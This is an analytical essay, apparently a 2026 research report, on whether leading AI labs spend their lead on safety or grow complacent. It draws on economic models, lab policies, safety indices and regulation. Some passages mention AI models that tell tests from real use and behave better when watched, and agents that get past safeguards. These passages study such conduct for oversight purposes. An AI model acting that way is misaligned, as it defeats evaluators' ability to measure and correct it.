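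Intel had to keep innovating because its chips lasted for years. In 2004, 82% of PC purchases replaced an older machine, so without AMD, Intel would have competed mainly with the chips people already owned. The result reverses if enough first-time buyers keep arriving, because a monopolist can sell them the existing design. Frontier AI is closer to that case because its market is growing fast and labs mostly charge by the month or by use, so they do not have to persuade customers to replace something they own.

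Another of Goettler and Gordon's simulations is closer to a secure lead. In it, Intel had an equally capable rival, and neither company could copy the other's advances. One eventually fell so far behind that it gave up, and the leader then cut its investment. The weak rival still held down the leader's prices, so the leader had less to gain from a better chip than a monopolist would. On average, processors improved 13% more slowly than when the two companies could copy each other. A secure leader may therefore be slower than either a monopolist or a company in a close race.

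In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2017) studied hard disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established companies lagged behind newcomers in innovation, although they had lower costs and strong reasons to innovate first. Igami estimates that reluctance to compete with their own products, known as the replacement effect, explains at least 57% of the gap (51% in a 2013 draft). This is good evidence against the view that leaders always use their advantage to stay ahead. But disk drives improved in modest steps, and the replacement effect is strongest when improvements are modest.

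### Google before ChatGPT

Google is the best example of a slow leader in AI itself. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In May 2021 the company demonstrated LaMDA, a chatbot that could hold a fluent conversation, but did not release it. Two of the engineers who built it, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left that year to start their own chatbot company. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google's executives had rejected their requests to make the chatbot public. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups try a restricted version.

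Google had good reasons for caution. LaMDA sometimes made things up, and people relied on Google for correct answers. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the company had to be more conservative than a start-up because its reputation was at stake. The replacement effect may also have contributed to its caution. Search and related advertising brought Google about $162 billion in 2022, more than half of its parent company's revenue. People who get an answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advert.

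OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red", according to the New York Times, which also reported a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept and to speed up its ethics reviews. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of Google's AI ethics team had overruled a risk assessment that Bard was not ready. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

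Google's slowness probably delayed powerful public chatbots, perhaps by a year or more. It slowed research much less, because Google kept training larger models and publishing much of what it learned. The slowness also lasted only as long as Google felt secure. When a rival moved first, Google dropped some of its caution just when it had the least time to test a product. A slow leader can therefore end up rushing more dangerously than a company that was racing all along.

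### Whether rivals slow down too

A leader's work helps its rivals move faster. They can read its research, as OpenAI did when it built its GPT models on Google's transformer. They can see from its products what is possible and what customers will pay for. They can also train on its models' answers, a method called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to train a small chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. A leader that published less and released later would give its rivals less to copy.

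But rivals that can make progress without the leader will soon overtake it. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and stops for six months. A rival that keeps its pace catches up after two months, so the pause delays progress in the most capable AI by only two months. If the rival slows to half its pace without a leader to follow, the delay is four months. Nobody has measured how much the leading labs depend on each other, but several have taken first place since early 2024, so they can advance without a leader to copy. Alexander's estimate that removing any one company would slow AI by less than 10% also implies that they depend on each other very little.

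Growth in computing power can shrink the delay further. A lab that pauses training usually keeps installing chips, so it can move faster when it resumes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a model where each lab's computing power doubles every six months, however the lab uses it. In the model, a lab that cuts the share it uses for capability research from 50% to 25% reaches the end of the race in about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the lab does the later work with many more chips.

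### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan models a race that begins when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three, but each lab counts only its own third of that loss. Arriving early also improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

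The table compares a free race with restraint by one lab and by all three. The 20-month figure for the rivals comes from Gan's formula for arrival times.

| Who slows down | Share of computing spent on capability research | Months to the end of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One lab | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at the others | 69 for that lab, about 20 for the others | 57% |
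| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| All three, with no limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

When one lab practically stops, the others slow down a little because they have one fewer serious competitor. The first very capable AI arrives only about two months later than it otherwise would. The lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, which is 27% of the reduction the same restraint would achieve if a rule imposed it on every lab.

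Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing on capability research, and chose the value of a head start to produce that result. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a much smaller gain. The three labs also start level, so the model shows what one lab's restraint might achieve, but not what a lab with a long lead could do.

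Most of the benefit in the second row comes from Gan's assumption that each lab creates a third of the danger. By a rough calculation from the hazard formula, about 14 of the 18 points come from the restrained lab's own models and only four from its rivals slowing down. If nearly all the danger came from whichever lab was in front, a leader that let others pass would achieve much less. The 2026 incidents give Gan's assumption some support, since models from four labs got into real companies' systems.

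### When racing or pacing is stable

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that neither company controls. There is no danger while the more capable of their AIs stays within what safety knowledge can handle, but beyond that point both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

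Fudenberg and Koh look for stable behaviour, meaning that neither company would gain by changing course alone. The result depends on the rate at which racing ahead of safety leads to disaster:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep up a safe pace;
- between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

Here α is how fast a company's profit grows with its own progress, β is how fast it shrinks with the rival's, and g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of capability research. When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. Raising g to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2. A constant disaster rate of 0.3 therefore makes pacing impossible when safety research is slow, but rules out permanent racing when it is fast. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because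 a company gives up less by keeping to a safe speed.

When racing and pacing are both stable, whether a leader benefits from slowing down depends on what its rival does after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, a slightly more capable company slows to the speed of safety research. If its rival draws level and then slows too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets only a brief safe period, loses its lead, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. That small loss is enough to stop a company that cares only about profit from slowing down. Above the upper limit, the leader benefits from slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

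The leader has to accept losing its lead in either case, because the follower keeps racing until it has caught up. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader in this model never slows down, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. This favors slowing down early over Alexander's plan to delay only at the last moment, though the companies in his plan would be acting out of conviction rather than for profit.

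Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the model. With a six-month delay and safety research at half speed, a company that cheats can gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before anyone notices. If the danger is moderate, pacing is stable only when the delay is short enough. If the danger is high, pacing can be stable however long the delay is, because neither company wants to race anyway. Frontier labs do have stronger models than the ones they have made public, so independent evaluators inside the labs could make restraint more attractive even if they found no faults.

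### Idle time and useful time

A slow leader might use the extra months for safety research, or it might do nothing with them. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves either way, but in Gan's model it depends partly on what the labs do:

danger = (danger from models in use + danger from advancing) × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge. At the rate Gan assumes, a year of normal safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. If nobody learned anything, S would stay at zero, and a delay would add months of exposure to existing models without making the next advance any safer. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs would not slow down in that case, and an industry-wide rule would not require them to.

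For illustration, suppose a lab's current model has about a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster each month it is in use, and moving to the next model carries an 18% chance. Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing, so the third row uses half the usual rate.

| What the lab does | Chance of disaster up to and including the next model |
|---|---|
| Goes ahead now | 18% |
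| Waits a year while nobody learns anything | 23% |
| Waits a year with no computing for safety | 15% |
| Waits a year with normal safety research | 10% |

A leader that slows down can lower the risk if people elsewhere use the time, for example to repair software or study existing models. It can't if safety research depends mainly on the leader's own staff and they have slowed down too. The leader's newest model may be the only one that shows a new kind of dangerous behaviour, so outside researchers could learn much less without access to it.

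Amodei makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that today's models offer plenty to study, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, OpenAI would have gained less by slowing down during the year GPT-4 led than a leader could gain by slowing down now. However, his view of 2023 also favors the company he runs, which kept building models throughout.

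### Proposals to slow everyone

Most current proposals are meant to slow every lab at once. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. In his September essay, Amodei proposed evaluators inside each lab, agreed limits among companies in democracies, and then talks with other governments. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed support.

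Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but objects that Amodei's own company was winning it in profits and customers, though OpenAI had by then retaken first place on the capabilities index. The objection has some force, because a rule that slows everyone equally also protects the leader, who might support it for that reason alone. The rule may still be a good one, but the leader's interest in it is a good reason for someone else to write it.

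On 29 September the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, contains no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

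Gan's model suggests that safety commitments of this kind would help less than they seem to. If every lab raised the safety share of its computing from 5% to 25%, racing labs would feel safer and raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, using computing that had served customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common limit on capability research as well, it would fall to about 4%. The model leaves out the revenue a lab would lose by serving fewer customers, so it probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up.

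Amodei proposed binding rules on 30 November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists them:

- companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block dangerous ones;
- evaluators inside each lab get roughly the same access as employees;
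- a speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement;
- the law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei argues that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk, even if every other lab is safe. One lab's restraint achieves little in Gan's model for much the same reason. Only the last two principles limit speed directly, although the power to block a model could also cause long delays.

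Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day, according to The Next Web. Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, and warned that it is easy to game and would push labs to do more of that training. If he is right, a lab could stay within the limit and still race, which would recreate the problem of hidden capabilities that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Kaplan offered to collaborate on better measures.

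The AI Futures Project supports several of Amodei's principles but thinks they would delay progress too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the group's estimates of the delay from Amodei's waiting periods for new models. If the 60-to-90-day wait he wants the law to require applied to every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

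These are median results from a model with very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. But they show why the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it slows progress. A rule that keeps new models out of AI research slows the process that is making every lab faster, whereas delaying one training run leaves most of that process unaffected.

Lifland's deeper disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety needs. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. The AI Futures Project expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China. It would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. If China refused, the group would have American labs resume as slowly as they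 could without losing to China. Even the year or two that Amodei hopes for is several times longer than any lead a frontier lab has held since early 2024, so a company could not provide that time by slowing down on its own.

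## How to tell safety reinvestment from complacency from outside

Outsiders can't tell how careful a leading lab is about safety from its release dates alone. If it takes three extra months to release a model, its staff may be testing the model thoroughly or just working slowly, and if it releases on schedule, it may have good automated tests or may be cutting corners to stay ahead. Outsiders need several kinds of evidence and need to decide what each would mean before they see it.

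### Signs to look for

The table lists nine signs and what each view predicts as a lab's lead grows. The predictions follow from the arguments for each view, but nobody has tested them as a set.

| Sign | If the lead pays for safety | If the lead breeds complacency | If the lab spends the lead on staying ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of computing power and staff | Rises | Holds steady, then drifts down | Stays about the same |
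| Time from end of training to release | Grows, with more testing | Same or longer, with no more testing | Stays short |
| Delays nobody forced | More, each for a stated purpose | Some, with no clear purpose | Very few |
| Time to detect and report incidents | Falls | Grows | Doesn't improve |
| Near misses reported | More, mostly found by the lab | Fewer, with outsiders finding more of them | Only what the rules require |
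| Who can stop a launch | Safety staff gain vetoes and use them | Vetoes exist but nobody uses them | Executives keep the last word |
| Departures of safety staff | Fewer | People leave because nobody listens | People leave over speed or a lack of chips |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Stay put or tighten | Stay put while the tests go stale | Loosen as models approach them |
| Policy on rivals | The lab drops clauses that let it match weaker rivals | Nobody revisits the clauses | The lab keeps the clauses in case it needs them |

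Most of these signs are weak evidence on their own. For example, a longer gap between training and release could reflect either safety reinvestment or slowness. It is better evidence of reinvestment if the lab says in advance what safety work it will do in that time and later publishes the results, including the bad ones.

The number of near misses a lab reports is easy to misread, and the share that the lab found itself is more useful. A lab that reports 40 in a year, two of them found by outsiders, is probably watching its models more closely than a lab that reports five, four of them found by outsiders.

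Researchers' departures are ambiguous too, because many at Anthropic could presumably afford to stop working after its shares began trading, and some may leave for that reason alone.

### What labs reveal

Outsiders can see some of the evidence for each sign, but a lab that wanted to look careful could distort most of it.

| Sign | Who publishes it in late 2026 | How complete it is | How a lab could game it |
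|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share | Anthropic, for research computing | One week | Relabel product work as safety, or pick a good week |
| Time to release | Labs, occasionally, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 | Patchy | Choose a convenient date for the end of training |
| Delays nobody forced | The labs that delay | Only delays they want people to know about | Describe a shortage of chips as caution |
| Detection and reporting time | Labs, in some incident reports | Key dates are often missing | Start the clock late |
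| Near misses | OpenAI and Anthropic, for selected cases | Nobody outside knows the total | Search less, or report only trivial cases |
| Who can stop a launch | Labs, in their safety policies | Covers formal powers, not their use | Give the veto to someone the chief executive can dismiss |
| Departures | Journalists and the people who leave | Misses quiet departures | Move staff to other teams, or restrict what they can say |
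| Thresholds | Labs, in their safety policies | The wording is public, but much of the evidence is not | Use vague wording, or tests that miss a model's full ability |
| Policy on rivals | Labs, in their safety policies | The wording is public | Write a clause broad enough to apply at any time |

Companies disclose staff numbers even less often than computing figures. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), asked them how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI and Anthropic listed their teams without giving their sizes.

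The time from training to release is hard to measure because labs keep adjusting a model after the main training run. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and had not mentioned them in the model's summary card. The gap before release looks shorter if a lab counts such changes as training, even though the testing is the same.

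A safety lapse can go undetected for a long time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping someone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August, about four months after the gap ended. The lapse of attention was serious, but Anthropic did not lead the capabilities index at any time in those eleven months. An outsider who first heard of the lapse in August, when Anthropic was ahead, could easily have blamed the lead. Analysts should therefore record when each incident began as well as when the public heard about it.

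Companies' written policies mostly provide weak powers to stop a launch. The institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group, that Google DeepMind had not made clear who could halt a release without executives' agreement, and that Meta's policy gave its board no power over such decisions. OpenAI has since given its head of safety and chief scientist vetoes over frontier reinforcement learning runs. If an OpenAI model never fails a review, outsiders won't know whether the vetoes are unnecessary or nobody dares to use them.

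### When spending rises and the share falls

Suppose a lab's total computing power grows from 100 units to 1,000, while the amount it uses for safety grows from 10 to 40. The lab could say that it has quadrupled its safety computing, and a critic could say that safety's share has fallen from 10% to 4%. Both claims would be true.

Whether the lab has become less careful depends partly on where the other 960 units went. The table compares two possibilities.

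| | Before | After, mostly for customers | After, mostly for capability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Capability research | 40 | 160 | 560 |
| Customers | 50 | 800 | 400 |
| Safety share of the total | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Safety computing per unit of capability research | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

A safety share of total computing doesn't show whether a lab's added computing went to customers or to capability research. If most of it went to customers, the lab has kept the same balance between safety and capability research. If most of it went to capability research, the lab is making its models stronger much faster than it is adding to safety work. Labs should therefore publish how much computing they use for safety research, capability research and customers. The 6% that Anthropic reported was a share of research computing, and would be 3% of its total computing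 if research used half of the total.

How much safety's share of computing matters depends on whether larger models need larger safety experiments. If researchers need a fixed amount of computing to find a certain flaw, quadrupling safety computing helps however fast the rest of the lab grows, but it may not be enough if the experiments must grow with the models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the second assumption, with safety learning depending on the share rather than the amount.

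Gan's paper also shows why it matters whether a lab takes extra safety computing from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces revenue but doesn't delay the lab's next model, while taking it from capability research also reduces the lab's lead. A lab that increases its safety share only by taking computing from customers may therefore be willing to lose revenue for safety but not to delay its models, as the third view predicts.

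In one of Gan's scenarios, moving computing from customers to safety and using much of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without slowing capability. But the scenario starts from a safety share of 5%, which Gan assumed rather than measured. Gan also points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can itself improve capability. To check a lab's figures for safety computing, an auditor would have to read descriptions of individual experiments, some of which would fit both categories.

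A single week's report of computing use is a poor basis for telling safety reinvestment from complacency. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which means the company can move it between uses. A lab that knew which week it would report could schedule its safety experiments for that week.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance and overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an old vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing fifteen people and injuring about 180.

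The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded in 2007 that BP had relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as a measure of safety while much of the equipment was in disrepair. BP had sought budget cuts of 25% in 1999 and another 25% for 2005. A separate panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates at its American refineries for good control of major hazards.

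Injury rates mostly count falls, cuts and burns. A manager can reduce them with handrails and gloves, which do nothing to stop a tower from overflowing. These injuries also happen often enough to count every month, but a refinery can go years without an explosion while its valves and alarms deteriorate. The Chemical Safety Board found many warnings that the injury rate did not capture. Operators had let the liquid rise too high in most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, and they began the last one even though staff had reported a faulty level gauge.

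The closest equivalent of an injury rate at an AI lab is the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests. Labs can measure it daily and improve it quickly, but a high refusal rate doesn't show whether thieves could steal the model or whether anyone monitors what it does inside the company. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute described passing safety benchmarks as "basic functionality". The institute acknowledges that it can't assess spending on the protection of model weights, because labs rarely disclose it. Any index built from public evidence will tend to reward measures like a high refusal rate.

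AI also adds a difficulty that BP did not have. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model may therefore behave better during a test than in real use, whereas an inspection doesn't change how a refinery's pressure gauge works.

After Texas City, the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published a standard in 2010 under which companies count leaks of dangerous material separately from injuries. They also track smaller warnings, such as how often a safety system is triggered and how many inspections are overdue. A frontier lab could similarly publish how often an AI agent got past every safeguard but one, how many serious alerts nobody answered in time, and how many planned tests the lab skipped. Those numbers would probably rise before a disaster, whereas the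 refusal rate might not change.

### What labs say about their rivals

Safety policies are among the easiest signs to check, because anyone can compare one version with the next. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published such policies by October 2025, and that at least six mentioned or implied the risk from rivals' models.

| Company | How its policy took rivals into account in October 2025 |
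|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could lower safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could lower safeguards on similar grounds, with conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Could relax security if public models with weaker security were about as capable |
| Meta | Counted a model as critical only if a disaster could not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Measured danger against tools already available, including open-weight models |
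| Amazon | Measured danger against existing tools, which could include other models |

In 2023, Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. It broadened this exception in October 2024, and OpenAI added a similar exception to its own policy in April 2025. Both changes came after GPT-4's long lead had ended, which fits models of racing between companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon provide less evidence because they published their first policies in February 2025 and had no earlier versions to weaken.

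These clauses can also make a leader look more committed to safety than it is. Under Meta's 2025 rule, a dangerous model counted as critical only while no other model could do the same harm, so the rule was strictest for a company in front. If a lab with such a policy pulls ahead and tightens its safeguards, it may be following the policy rather than choosing to use its lead for safety.

The reasoning behind the clauses is weakest for models that might escape their makers' control. Williams and colleagues note that if one such model carries a 1% chance of disaster, a second could double that chance. On misuse, they note that a criminal may not know that a rival's weaker model exists, or may combine two models to do more harm than either allows alone. It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Act lets companies measure safety risks against their rivals' models.

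By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treats this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. A lead is unlikely to be the cause, because all four companies retreated and at most one of them was ahead at any time.

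### Grades and risk reports

The Safety Index is the broadest public comparison of AI companies. For its July 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received the highest score, 2.66 out of 4.3 (a C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (both a C). Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its preparations against existential risk.

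The three companies with the best models also got the best grades, but they have more money and more staff to write safety documents, so the grades don't establish that leading labs are safer. According to Axios, Mistral objected that the index penalises open models. The evidence behind the grades also predates Anthropic's lead, since the institute stopped collecting it on 3 June, six days before Anthropic took first place on the capabilities index.

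OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C between the index's winter and summer editions, while the company went from trailing Google to a narrow lead. This small drop is weak evidence of complacency, or of any change inside OpenAI, because the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer, and it lets reviewers weigh the evidence as they see fit. The index would be more useful for telling reinvestment from complacency if the institute also regraded each company on a fixed set of indicators.

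Companies' own risk reports go into much more detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 covers models it had not released and explains how it monitors the use of models inside the company. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in the report. Anthropic was leading at the time, and a complacent lab would be less likely to raise its estimate. The report also lists new thresholds for two dangers, automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. A new threshold may be stricter or looser than the old one, so a reader has to check which existing models would cross each.

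METR's reviews allow a rough comparison between a time when Anthropic was behind and a time when it was ahead. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by other evidence, including its own tests.

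METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, again agrees that the risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR therefore found Anthropic somewhat overconfident in both reviews, so comparing them gives no sign that taking the lead made the company more or less careful. METR had much more access for the second review, though, so it could have found problems that it would have missed in the first.

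The August report was also more confident in public than in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup was above two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's staff evidently still doubted themselves, but an outsider who saw only the public version could have mistaken careful corporate wording for overconfidence inside the lab.

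The terms of these reviews have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the August report itself when they examined another part of it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions. For the assessment that METR published in November, Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions, so readers can at least see where evidence is missing.

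### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety policy, explain any important change to it within 30 days, and publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

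The rule on policy changes is the most useful for telling the three views apart, because a lab can no longer quietly move a threshold as a model approaches it. The incident rule is less helpful because it covers only severe cases, and the state keeps individual reports confidential and publishes anonymous totals from 2027. Outsiders could not tell from those totals whether a particular lab became slower to notice problems after it took the lead. Labs also send the state summaries of risks from internal model use, but these are not public either.

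Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to send regulators a detailed report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days of learning about them, depending on the harm. They also agree to provide enough staff and computing power to manage the risks, but the code sets no minimum share of either. Companies publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks, so regulators will know far more than the public.

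Under both sets of rules, the reporting period begins when the company learns of an incident. A lab that took ten months to notice a fault and two weeks to report it could meet California's deadline. Labs will also tend to report just before the deadline, whether or not they are in the lead. The time between the start of an incident and its discovery is therefore a much better measure of attention than reporting time, but neither set of rules requires labs to publish it.

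### A test

Researchers could test the three views by measuring how a lab changes when its lead changes, and comparing that with how its rivals change over the same months. Suppose a lab takes the lead and its average time from training to release grows from 40 days to 60, while its rivals' average grows from 40 to 50. Ten of the extra 20 days probably come from something that affected everyone, such as a new law, and the other ten might come from the lead.

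Researchers should publish their predictions in advance. Mowshowitz recounts how Amodei and Calvin reached opposite conclusions about the same period at Anthropic by listing different evidence. To avoid this, researchers would have to specify beforehand which signs they will count, how they define safety work, how long they will wait for a change, and how big it must be. For instance, they might predict that if labs use a lead to invest more in safety, a lab that gives 6% of its research computing to safety will give at least 7.5% within six months of gaining a three-month lead.

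Rivals are an imperfect comparison, because a lab that loses the lead may change its own testing. If the new leader keeps testing for 40 days while the lab it overtook cuts its tests to 30, comparing the two would suggest that the lead added ten days of testing, even though the leader changed nothing. A lab that was third before and after the change would be a better comparison than the one that lost first place.

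A lab's safety choices can also affect its lead. A lab may take the lead because it cut its testing, or lose it because it stopped to fix a security problem. The most useful cases would therefore be those where a lab's lead grew for reasons outside its control, such as a rival's failed training run.

Other events can produce the same pattern as a lead. Revenue often rises when a lab has the best model, so researchers would need to compare labs with similar revenue growth to separate the effect of revenue from that of a secure lead. A shock can hide the effect of a lead completely, as the Hugging Face breach did when OpenAI slowed its training while Anthropic led the index. New laws affect several labs at once, so comparing labs over the same months removes part of the laws' influence, but a law that applies only to labs above a certain size may affect the leader first.

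The test also needs many changes of leader. If a lead had no effect, a safety measure would be equally likely to rise or fall each time. With 12 changes, the measure would have to move in the predicted direction at least ten times to make chance an unlikely explanation. Chance alone would produce that result about 2% of the time, compared with about 7% for at least nine. The real changes involve the same few labs, so they are not independent and the evidence would be weaker than these figures suggest. Most recent leads have been too short for a lab to feel secure or hire many people. For now, researchers could study only signs that change quickly, such as testing times and responses to alerts, and would learn more about the effects of being ahead than the effects of feeling secure.

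Planting harmless faults would test attention more directly. An evaluator working inside a lab could leave an expired key in use or trigger a fake alert, then time the response. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails for the same reason. Slower responses as the lead grew would be good evidence of complacency, and a lab could do well on the test only by staying alert.

Most of the data needed for the main test are not public. Researchers would need monthly figures for computing power and staff, defined the same way at every lab. They would also need the dates when each model finished training, entered internal use and passed its tests, and a log of incidents and of launches that somebody tried to stop. To know whether a lead was secure, they would need the lab's own forecasts of when rivals would catch up. Disclosure can also decline. Stanford's institute for human-centred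 AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with computing power among the main gaps.

Evaluators with employee-like access could collect much of this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes one such team, from METR. To give away few secrets, evaluators could publish only whether each measure rose or fell. But they would have to compare labs, which METR tried to avoid in its pilot with four companies. Those companies could also leave the pilot without any announcement. If labs could do the same in this test, those with the worst results would be the most likely to leave.
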